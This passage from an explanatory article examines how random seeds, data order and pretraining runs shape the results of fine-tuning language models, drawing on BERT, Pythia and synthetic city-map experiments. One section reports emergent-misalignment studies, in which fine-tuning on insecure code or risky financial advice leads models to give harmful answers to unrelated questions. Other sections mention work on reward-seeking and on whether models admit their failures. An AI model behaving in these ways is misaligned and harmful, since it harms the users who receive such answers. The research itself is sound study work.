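However, group membership accounts for only about 29% of the variance in the overlap scores, as calculated from the groups' sizes, means and standard deviations. The rest is variance between networks in the same group. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes dividing the networks by HANS score as essentially equivalent to dividing them by connectivity, which overstates the match. The larger group's scores had a standard deviation of 11 points, so if they followed a bell curve, eight or nine of its 88 members would also have scored below 16%.

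Juneja and colleagues predicted the HANS scores better with a finer measure, how much closer each network was to one group's centre than to the other's. This correlated with the scores at more than 0.65, compared with 0.49 when calculated with ordinary barriers. The plain distance between the networks' weights was also a strong predictor, so the gaps may reflect whatever separates the strategies rather than cause the separation.

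### When and why the groups form

Juneja and colleagues also fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether two questions on the website Quora mean the same thing. The copies again fell into two groups, which the researchers compared at three stages of fine-tuning. Copies near the boundary sometimes drifted towards the larger group, but those near the centre of either group moved closer to it. Further training would therefore probably not have moved most of the weaker group's copies into the stronger group. The groups' behaviour differed only slightly this time, with average scores of 0.436 and 0.424, on a scale from 0 to 1, on a test with rearranged words.

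In these experiments, one seed set both the output layer's initial weights and the order of the examples, so either could have determined which group a network joined. In a third task, judging whether English sentences are grammatical, the runs differed only in data order. One of the 48 copies ended up apart from the rest, and it was the best at judging sentences from unfamiliar sources. Data order alone can separate a copy from the others, but a single case gives little idea of how often this happens.

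The other clue came from training the new output layer first, with BERT frozen, and then training the whole network. When only this layer is learning, the loss has no separate valleys, so all the copies should reach about the same output layer before BERT begins to change. With this procedure, the groups largely disappeared. This suggests that the random output layer is an important influence, but the procedure also protects BERT from the early disruption caused by an untrained output layer, so it changed more than one thing.

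The pretrained model matters too. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer. Its fine-tuned copies did better on HANS and formed no clear groups, although the gaps between them were about as large as those between copies of BERT. The two strategies may therefore be specific to one checkpoint.

### Repeated fine-tuning of current models

BERT needed a new output layer for each task. Current language models respond to every task by writing text, so they keep the layer they have. The random starting weights now often come from LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning that freezes a layer's pretrained weights W and trains two small matrices, A and B:

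W′ = W + BA

A starts with random values and B with zeros, so BA is zero and every copy behaves identically until training begins. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the seed sets A's initial values and the data order, much as it set the output layer and data order for BERT. The researchers had expected an error of 3.4 percentage points from their choice of 1,000 test questions, but differences between training runs were about twice as large.

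The most informative recent experiments concern emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing code with security flaws, leads it to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models with between 4 billion and 671 billion weights on 5,400 code examples. With each of two seeds, they trained one copy on insecure code and a comparison copy on secure code. Each copy then completed 240 sentences three times, and another AI model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for how well they matched human values. The effect is how much lower the insecure-code copy scored than the secure-code copy.

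| Model | Weights | Effect, seed 100 | Effect, seed 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Two models became misaligned with both seeds, three with only one, and the other seven showed no significant effect with either. A researcher who had used only seed 100 would have counted two susceptible models instead of five.

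Two runs per model are too few to estimate a model's chance of becoming misaligned. A model with a 30% chance in each run would show no misalignment in two runs 49% of the time, so some of the seven may be susceptible. Seed 200 also produced the larger effect in all five models. If the seeds had no systematic effect, one of them would produce the larger effect in all five only one time in 16. If a seed gave every model the same order of examples, that order may have been partly responsible, but five models are too few to tell.

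Seeds may differ partly in how quickly they lead to misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints during the 43 steps of fine-tuning and found that misalignment appeared late, after a model had learned most of the coding task. In Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment was at step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. A copy that was still aligned at step 43 might have become misaligned with a little more training, just as a slow blood stem cell can look restricted to platelets if researchers stop watching too early.

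Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) reported a result compatible with this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with various learning rate schedules, hoping that some would lead to a different solution. They looked for pairs of runs in which the one that had learned the training data better was less misaligned. The largest such difference shrank steadily as they used more test answers, as measurement error would. In this setting, how misaligned a copy became depended mainly on how well it had learned the data. However, they varied the schedule, not the seed, and used only one model and one dataset for this test.

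### How much the runs vary

Other recent results range from almost no variation between runs to enough to reverse a conclusion. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning experiment five times, each with a different random selection of documents from the same pool. The tracked behaviour appeared in 82 to 86% of the fine-tuned models' answers. Each rate came from roughly 200 to 245 answers. With samples that size, the highest and lowest rates from five identical networks would typically differ by about 6 points, so the experiment found no sign that the runs differed.

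In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers trained five copies for each combination of model and dataset. Fine-tuning always made the model more harmful on a standard test, but the size of the increase varied with the seed. In the most variable case, a small Llama model, the harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82.

The results in *Why2Speak* (2026) were less stable. The study used reinforcement learning, which trains a model with rewards for good outputs instead of examples to copy. It compared two kinds of reward, with three seeds each, and measured how strongly the models' behaviour depended on their reasoning. The three runs rewarded for accuracy scored +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and the three rewarded for faithful reasoning scored +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. Each run's result was statistically significant on its own, even though the accuracy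 runs differed in sign. A significance test within one run treats the model's many answers as separate evidence, but they all come from one network, much as sister cells come from one ancestor, so it takes several runs to find out what a reward does.

Data order alone can also matter. *Dual-Node NVIDIA DGX Spark over Tailscale* (2026), a small technical report, describes two sets of runs that used the same examples in different orders. Their scores on questions about cybersecurity reports from the training data differed by 13 points. Loss on held-out text could not have predicted this gap because it was nearly identical across runs. But two runs of the same setup differed by up to 10.8 points, so with so few runs the 13-point gap may be mostly ordinary variation.

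The closest match to the strict branching design is in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026). The researchers stopped a reinforcement learning run partway, restored the saved state exactly and continued it several times with the same order of training problems, so that only the later random choices differed. In reinforcement learning these choices change the training data, because the model learns from answers it samples itself. Repeating a continuation with the same random numbers on another machine gave exactly the same result. The researchers scored the finished models by whether they admitted their failures, and found that this behavior was unstable under reinforcement learning.

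None of these studies checked whether current models fall into groups like those of BERT, and the evidence on the barriers is only indirect. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune language models as specialists and measured the barriers between them. The barriers grew with longer training but stayed below 0.35, even at five times the reference length. The researchers believe that LoRA's small matrices keep the models in the region of the pretrained weights. Full fine-tuning has no such restriction, and when Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned copies of MultiBERT and OLMo-1B after one small change, the copies sometimes had substantial barriers between them.

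### One pretrained checkpoint

McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned all 100 of their networks from the same pretrained BERT, so the scores show how much the outcome of fine-tuning that checkpoint varies when the output layer and the data order change together. In the mixed-clone formula, the scores provide an estimate of p for one starting point but not of Var(p).

The spread of outcomes can differ between pretrained models. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned BERT-base and BERT-large 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points across the copies of BERT-base and 2.24 points across those of BERT-large. These models differ in size as well as in pretrained weights, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the pretraining seed.

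McCoy and colleagues guessed that HANS scores would vary even more if pretraining were also repeated. Testing this requires several models that differ only in their pretraining seed, with many fine-tuned copies of each. Yang and Park (2026) used this design on small networks in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*.

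## Training the same architecture from different seeds

Researchers would have to train BERT from scratch with several seeds to learn how much a different pretraining run would have changed McCoy and colleagues' results for their 100 copies of it.

The seed usually changes both the initial weights and the data order, so runs from different seeds never share a state, and comparing them cannot show when a particular run's outcome became fixed. If two runs are equally accurate up to step 10,000 and then diverge, the cause could be a difference in the initial weights or a batch that one run received at step 9,000. The accuracy curves would look the same either way.

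### Fifty language models

*PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 pretraining runs of Pythia, a family of open language models, using ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Every run took 143,000 steps through a collection of about 300 billion tokens of English text. The seed changed both the order of the text and how it was divided into sequences, because the software shuffles whole documents before packing them into sequences of fixed length. Each run therefore trained on sequences that no other run received.

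Runs of the same size were similar by most measures. Their average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds and increased with size. The team also trained small classifiers, called probes, to extract information such as a word's part of speech from the networks' internal activity. The probes' accuracy began to rise around step 1,000 and levelled off by about step 10,000 for most tasks, regardless of seed.

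The models agreed much less on individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of questions that two models answer identically and p_e is the share expected by chance. If the models choose each of four options about equally often, p_e is 25%, and a κ of 0.5 means that they agree on 62.5% of the questions. From about step 10,000 onwards, κ between seeds stayed near 0.5. It had peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, when the models were only starting to do better than guessing. The team suspects that all the models had begun by choosing the same wrong answers, so some of the early agreement reflected shared ignorance.

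Two of the 50 runs, both of 410-million-weight models, clearly turned out differently from the rest, with spikes in their loss and sudden drops in accuracy. To see how they went wrong, the team summarised the weights at each checkpoint with statistics such as their variance and used these to divide training into five stages. The other runs passed through the stages in order, but the two outliers entered one stage too early and never made the usual move to the next. This happened long before their accuracy dropped. However, the researchers could not use it to predict failures early, and they needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict a run's final score reliably.

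Two failures in ten runs give only a rough estimate of the failure rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%. Zhang, Garg and colleagues used more seeds in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026). They mixed random tokens into the training text and counted how often the loss rose and failed to recover. When they trained a 1.3-billion-weight model four times, changing only the seed, two of the runs failed, so they trained 20 seeds for each setting. In a 35-layer model with 2.5 billion weights, random tokens making up 5% of the text caused 15% of the runs to fail. No run on clean text failed at any model size they studied.

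### Similar timing, different locations

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) adapted a method from single-cell biology to compare the internal development of networks. Biologists often use a program called UMAP to draw maps that place cells with similar gene expression close together. Wang and colleagues mapped pieces of text instead. Their network had 16 attention heads, which move information between tokens. In place of gene expression, they gave each piece of text 16 numbers, one per head, that estimate how strongly the head promotes or suppresses the next token.

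The team trained four small language models, each with about 3 million weights, from different initial weights and data orders. During training, the UMAP plot of the model they studied most closely separated into areas for different kinds of text, such as word endings, numbers and repeated phrases. The same kinds of text tended to appear in the same areas for all four seeds, and the plots developed in a very similar way, with some differences. The comparison is fairly coarse, because UMAP distorts the overall arrangement of the data and four runs would probably miss an uncommon outcome.

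Networks can also learn a skill at the same time but in different layers. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied how Pythia models use a neighbouring word to interpret an ambiguous one, as with "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They repeated the analysis on nine seeds of the 14-million-weight model. In every seed, the skill improved sharply at similar checkpoints, and attention to the neighbouring word changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. But the head that attended most to this word was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the others.

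Blood progenitors similarly become monocytes by two routes, and the resulting cells look much the same. Where the skill is located matters to researchers who want to change a network. Rivière and Trott impaired the skill in the main model by disabling two heads in layer 3, but the same intervention might do much less in a seed that relies on layer 4.

### The case that most variation is harmless

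Keller Jordan's *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* argues that different seeds usually produce equally good networks, even when their test scores differ. Jordan trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 60,000 times at each of four training lengths. After the full 64 epochs, the average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. The highest accuracy was 1.4 points above the lowest, a larger gap than the one between the top two methods for most of the benchmark's history.

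A test set is a sample of images, so a network that scores well on it might do no better than others on new images. To check, Jordan split the 10,000 test images into halves and picked the quarter of runs that did best on one half. On the other half, these runs were only 0.02 points better than average.

This is what would happen if each network's mistakes were independent of one another. Suppose a share ε_i of the runs misclassify image i, and a mistake on one image tells us nothing about the others. The variance of the test error across runs is then

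(1/n²) · Σ ε_i(1 − ε_i)

where n is the number of test images. For the 64-epoch runs, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, very close to the observed 0.149.

Subtracting the predicted variance from the observed variance estimates how much the networks differ in true accuracy, meaning their accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images. The result is √(0.149² − 0.145²), or about 0.034 points (0.033 when Jordan uses unrounded figures). Runs that stopped after four epochs differed much more, by an estimated 0.52 points.

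The networks can still label the same image differently. Suppose their votes are calibrated, so that about 30% of the images that 30% of the runs label as cats really are cats. A theorem by Jiang and colleagues, which Jordan also proves, then implies that two runs disagree, on average, on as many images as each gets wrong. At 5.6% error, that is about 560 of the 10,000 test images. The seed would barely affect average accuracy, but it could determine the label given to any of those 560 images.

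Jordan also found two cases in which seeds produced real differences in quality. One was unstable training, such as fine-tuning BERT-large, where the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 2.08 points, about ten times that of BERT-base. The other was testing on data unlike the training data. Among 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, the standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 points on a set of sketches. The claim that variation is harmless therefore applies to the average accuracy of fully and stably trained networks on familiar kinds of data.

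### Measures that depend on the seed

The studies that report large differences between seeds mostly measure something else. Yang and Park trace part of this literature to *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020). A training recipe is underspecified if several solutions fit the data equally well and something arbitrary, such as the seed, determines which one a run finds.

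In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on addition from hundreds of seeds. They trained the models on sums with up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits to see whether they had learned a general method. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly failed. The split was not just a product of all-or-nothing scoring, because the same groups appeared when the team used a continuous measure instead, the highest loss on any token of the answer.

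These groups could explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Suppose 30% of runs succeed at one size and 70% at the next. A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 49% chance of seeing a failure followed by a success, which looks like a sudden jump even though the odds may have changed gradually. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the share of successful runs rose gradually over most of the range. There was also a real threshold, since no single-layer model could handle the longer sums.

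The team also tested a half-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, a language model from Alibaba. They made 80 copies, each with new random weights in the last attention layer and the output layer, and trained each one on news articles mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When MMLU made up 10% of the training text, some copies scored close to 0% on it and the rest scored 25% or more.

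Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the main difference between copies was whether they had learned to answer in the required format. A model with 1.5 billion weights learned the format in every run. The 80 copies shared most of their pretrained weights, so the experiment is closer to the BERT study than to training from scratch.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes an experiment that varied the initial weights and the data order separately, using five seeds for the weights and three for the order. Neither affected accuracy on familiar data. On out-of-distribution data, changing only one of them often shifted accuracy by at least 10 percentage points, and in the most extreme case by more than 90. Weights and order had about the same influence.

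Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured certified robustness, which is stricter than accuracy. It is the share of test images for which a program can prove that no pixel change up to a fixed size would alter the network's answer. They trained ten networks to read handwritten digits and tried to certify 100 images for each. The networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points, but at one size of pixel change, their certified robustness averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points.

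The small image sample cannot explain such a spread. If the result for each image were independent, the standard deviation would be at most 5 points. The networks that did well on the first 50 images also did well on the other 50, with a correlation of at least 0.966. But Le and Cao stopped training each network when its test accuracy reached 99.4%, which helped make the accuracies so similar. The program also had only five minutes per image, so some networks may have scored badly because their robustness was hard to prove.

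They found less variation in ten networks trained to detect frost in images of Mars. The standard deviation was usually 5 to 6 points and at most 11.8. The correlation between the two halves of the images was as low as 0.311, so chance could account for much of that spread. Even so, the variation among the digit networks is a problem for research on robustness. Le and Cao found 11 papers that reported improvements of 2 to 10 points without confidence intervals, and a new seed can make a larger difference than that.

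| Study | Similar across seeds | Different across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Van der Wal and colleagues | Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests | Answers to individual questions |
| *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* | True accuracy on familiar images | Accuracy on sketches |
| *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* | Accuracy on familiar data | Accuracy on out-of-distribution data |
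| Le and Cao | Accuracy on handwritten digits | Certified robustness on the same kind of image |

### A lottery among 278 networks

Yang and Park looked for the cause of such differences in an artificial setting where they knew what a good solution looked like. Their training data described 5,175 cities through short statements about distances, angles and other geometric relations. Each city had a code, such as p_6400, and the network never received the cities' coordinates. To predict the statements well, the network had to use these relations to learn something like a map of the cities.

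They pretrained 278 small language models for 656,000 steps each, changing only the seeds for the initial weights and data order. The final losses all fell within a 5% band. They then fine-tuned every network on a new task. Given four cities, the network had to output the angle between the line joining the first two and the line joining the last two. An answer within 10 degrees counted as correct.

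In each fine-tuning example, either all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere. The test mixed cities from the two groups to measure out-of-distribution generalization. A network is unlikely to pass it unless it has placed both groups on a common map.

On the mixed questions, the networks' accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Random guesses would score 0.06, and always giving the most common angle would score 0.10. Networks whose pretraining never related the two groups reached at most 0.20, so Yang and Park counted only scores above 0.205 as generalization. By this standard, 62 networks generalized, 15 of them with scores of 0.30 or more, and 216 did not. Most of the failures had still learned the fine-tuning task, since the median network correctly answered 89% of new questions about cities in a single group.

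Pretraining loss predicted the final score poorly. The correlation between them was −0.41, which accounts for 17% of the variation in the score. Only two of the 27 networks with the lowest loss scored in the top 15, about as many as a random choice of 27 would include.

To remove the small differences in loss between runs, the researchers took a checkpoint from each of 266 runs when it reached a chosen loss, which was nearly the same for every run. After fine-tuning, these checkpoints scored between 0.08 and 0.45. A run's score from this checkpoint had a correlation of 0.84 with its score from the end of pretraining, so the ranking had mostly formed by then. Some of this agreement was inevitable, because the slowest runs reached the chosen loss only at the end of pretraining. This test doesn't show when each run's likely outcome became fixed, and to find that out the researchers would have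 to branch runs from earlier checkpoints.

### How much depends on pretraining

A low score could also result from bad luck in fine-tuning. Yang and Park therefore chose 43 pretrained networks at random and fine-tuned each one ten times with different data orders. This resembles the sister-cell experiments, except that the copies are exact.

The analysis starts with two estimates of variance. One, MS_between, measures how much the 43 networks' average scores differ from one another, multiplied by ten because each average comes from ten runs. The other, MS_within, measures how much the ten scores of a single network differ. Their ratio is

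F = MS_between / MS_within

If the choice of pretrained network made no difference, F would be about 1. Otherwise, it should be about 1 + 10 · σ_b²/σ_w², where σ_b² is the variance between pretrained networks and σ_w² is the variance that fine-tuning adds. Yang and Park obtained F = 28.9. Solving for the pretrained network's share of the total variance gives

σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²) = (F − 1) / (F − 1 + 10) = 27.9 / 37.9 = 0.736

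This quantity is the intraclass correlation, which Yang and Park used to get their figure of 73.6% for the pretraining seed. It means that if researchers fine-tuned two copies of every pretrained network, the scores of the two copies would have a correlation of about 0.74. The standard deviations that Yang and Park report, 0.036 between networks and 0.021 within them, give almost the same value.

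They also fine-tuned seven networks with 14 data orders each and obtained a share of 89.9%. They had selected those seven to cover the range from worst to best, which makes the differences between networks larger than usual, so 73.6% is the better estimate for this training recipe.

The remaining 26.4% depends on what varies during fine-tuning. Only the data order varied in this experiment, while McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT also had different initial weights in the output layer. Fine-tuning could therefore account for a larger share in other experiments.

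The overall share also combines networks that behaved very differently. The best of the seven scored between 0.34 and 0.45 with every data order, and the worst two never exceeded 0.10. The three in the middle passed with some orders and failed with others, and one of them ranged from 0.09 to 0.31. In the mixed-clone formula, the probability p of passing was close to 0 or 1 for some of these pretrained networks and in between for others.

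### Swapping initial weights and data orders

A pretrained network might perform well because of its initial weights, its data order or the combination of the two. Yang and Park took ten pretraining runs that covered the full range of scores and paired each run's initial weights with the data order of every other run. They pretrained a network in full from each of the 90 new combinations and then fine-tuned it.

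The initial weights from the best runs did not do well with other data orders, so good initial weights were not enough to produce a high score. A run's original score had a correlation of −0.12 with the average score of its initial weights under the other nine data orders, and 0.02 with the average score of its data order under other initial weights. The best run's initial weights averaged only 0.15 with other data orders, and its data order averaged 0.18 with other initial weights.

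A new combination could also outscore both of the runs it came from. One scored 0.36, while the runs that supplied its weights and its data order scored 0.25 and 0.30. Of the 90 combinations, 14 scored above 0.205. If each combination's score were a new random draw from the original distribution, about 20 would be expected, and 14 is within the normal range of chance.

This fits the experiments in which Summers and Dinneen changed one digit of one weight. If early training greatly magnifies small differences, the same data order can lead two sets of initial weights to unrelated solutions. The researchers trained each combination only once, so they could not measure how much of the variation came from fine-tuning. But the original ten scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.41, a much wider spread than the 0.021 of variation that fine-tuning typically adds.

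A network's advantage seems to form during pretraining and to depend on the combination of its initial weights and the sequence of data it is trained on, not on the initial weights alone. By the time fine-tuning begins, the advantage is a lasting property of the network.

### Transferring a good representation

Fine-tuning in these experiments started with a fresh optimizer, so whatever made a pretrained network good or bad had to be in its weights. It was a hidden variable that the loss alone did not show. Yang and Park suspected that it was the network's internal representation of the cities, the pattern of activity that a city's code produces inside the network. They measured this representation after the fifth of six layers.

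The researchers first tested whether a correct map would be enough by running a separate version of the experiment, in which they fed each city's true coordinates into the network throughout pretraining and fine-tuning. The average score on mixed questions rose from 0.17 to 0.90. When they shuffled the coordinates, giving each city a consistent but wrong location, the score stayed at 0.17. This shows that a good map helps, but it doesn't show that the 278 networks differed mainly in their maps.

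For a more direct test, they copied the representation of one of the best networks, the teacher, into two of the worst. They continued pretraining each weak network on ordinary text while adding a penalty for differing from the teacher:

penalty = ‖h(x) − h_teacher(x)‖²

where h(x) is the network's activity after layer 5 when it reads text x, and h_teacher(x) is the teacher's. They then fine-tuned the weak network with the penalty still in place. For comparison, they trained copies of the same weak networks to imitate the teacher's behaviour, meaning the probabilities it gives to each possible next token.

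They did the same with a third network whose pretraining data never related the Americas to the rest of the world.

| Network receiving the transfer | Ordinary fine-tuning | After copying behaviour | After copying representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weak network | 0.096 | 0.073 | 0.280 |
| Second weak network | 0.075 | 0.073 | 0.271 |
| Network with unrelated city groups | 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.320 |

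After copying the teacher's behaviour, the weak networks chose the same most likely next token as the teacher in 83 or 84% of cases, up from 81%. They still failed the mixed questions, even when the researchers made the imitation five times as strong (0.110 and 0.104). Two networks can therefore give nearly the same answers during pretraining and perform very differently afterwards.

The result in the third network is more striking because extra data had failed to help such networks. After pretraining, Yang and Park had given them statements relating the two groups, and none of 25 runs scored above 0.205.

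These results are better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the representation and the outcome changed with it. Jindal and colleagues used the same reasoning when they altered transcription factors to see whether a cell's fate would change. With networks, however, researchers can transfer an entire internal representation without first identifying which part matters.

Researchers have not yet worked out why some of the networks scored higher than others. Simple descriptions of the networks' maps, such as how many dimensions they used, barely correlated with the scores. The best predictor was how well a linear probe could read the answer from the pretrained network's activity before fine-tuning. It had a correlation of 0.32 with the final score, and the top tenth of networks by this measure included 7 of the 15 best.

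Two other results call for caution. The transferred representation needed the penalty to stay in place during fine-tuning. When the researchers removed it beforehand, the two weak networks ended at only 0.13 and 0.10. A teacher's own score was also a poor guide to how much it would help. In a test with 29 teachers and three weak networks, the improvement correlated at −0.21 with the teacher's score after ordinary fine-tuning.

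Yang and Park also fine-tuned every network with a penalty for changing its own representation. Across 274 teachers, the improvement had a correlation of 0.70 with the teacher's score under this procedure, much higher than with its score after ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning can apparently damage a good representation, so a network's score depends both on what it learned in pretraining and on how much of that remains after fine-tuning.

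### The same test in Pythia

The cities are a convenient test because the right map is known, but real language models do not learn from neat geometric statements. Yang and Park therefore repeated the transfer in Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million weights, using the ten seeds of each from the PolyPythias collection. They invented 400 people, 60 cities and 20 countries. During fine-tuning, the models learned which city each person lived in and which country each city was in. They also saw questions about which country 240 of the people lived in. The models were then tested on the countries of the other 160, which required combining two separate facts.

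The ten seeds scored between 0.21 and 0.32 at the smaller size and between 0.30 and 0.54 at the larger one. For the weakest small model, copying a strong seed's representation at layer 10 of 12 raised the score from 0.222 to 0.403, compared with 0.256 when the model was penalized for changing its own representation. Copying behaviour again did little, even though the models then agreed on 92 to 96% of next tokens.

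The researchers got a similar result with the larger models when they copied one of the last few layers. One weak model improved from 0.278 to between 0.47 and 0.56, and another from 0.370 to between 0.48 and 0.55. Copying at layer 16 of 24 added little, and an earlier attempt with layers 8 and 12 and a stronger penalty had failed. The researchers chose later layers and weaker penalties after that failure, so the size of the improvement partly reflects those settings.

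Two of the ten larger models were failed runs that van der Wal and colleagues identified as outliers. Yang and Park describe their weak models by score rather than by seed number, so one or both of the weak models may have been these failed runs. In that case, the transfer would partly have repaired a damaged network. The smaller models had no such outliers, so their result is easier to interpret.

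The Pythia experiments also cannot confirm the figure of 73.6%, because Yang and Park fine-tuned each of the ten seeds only once and so could not separate the effect of pretraining from that of fine-tuning. The intraclass correlation is known only for small networks trained on the artificial map, with one new task and a demanding test. Zhao and colleagues found that larger models learned the multiple-choice format more reliably, so the pretraining seed may matter less in larger models, at least for skills they can learn easily. Testing this would require several pretraining runs of a much larger model, each followed by repeated fine-tuning.
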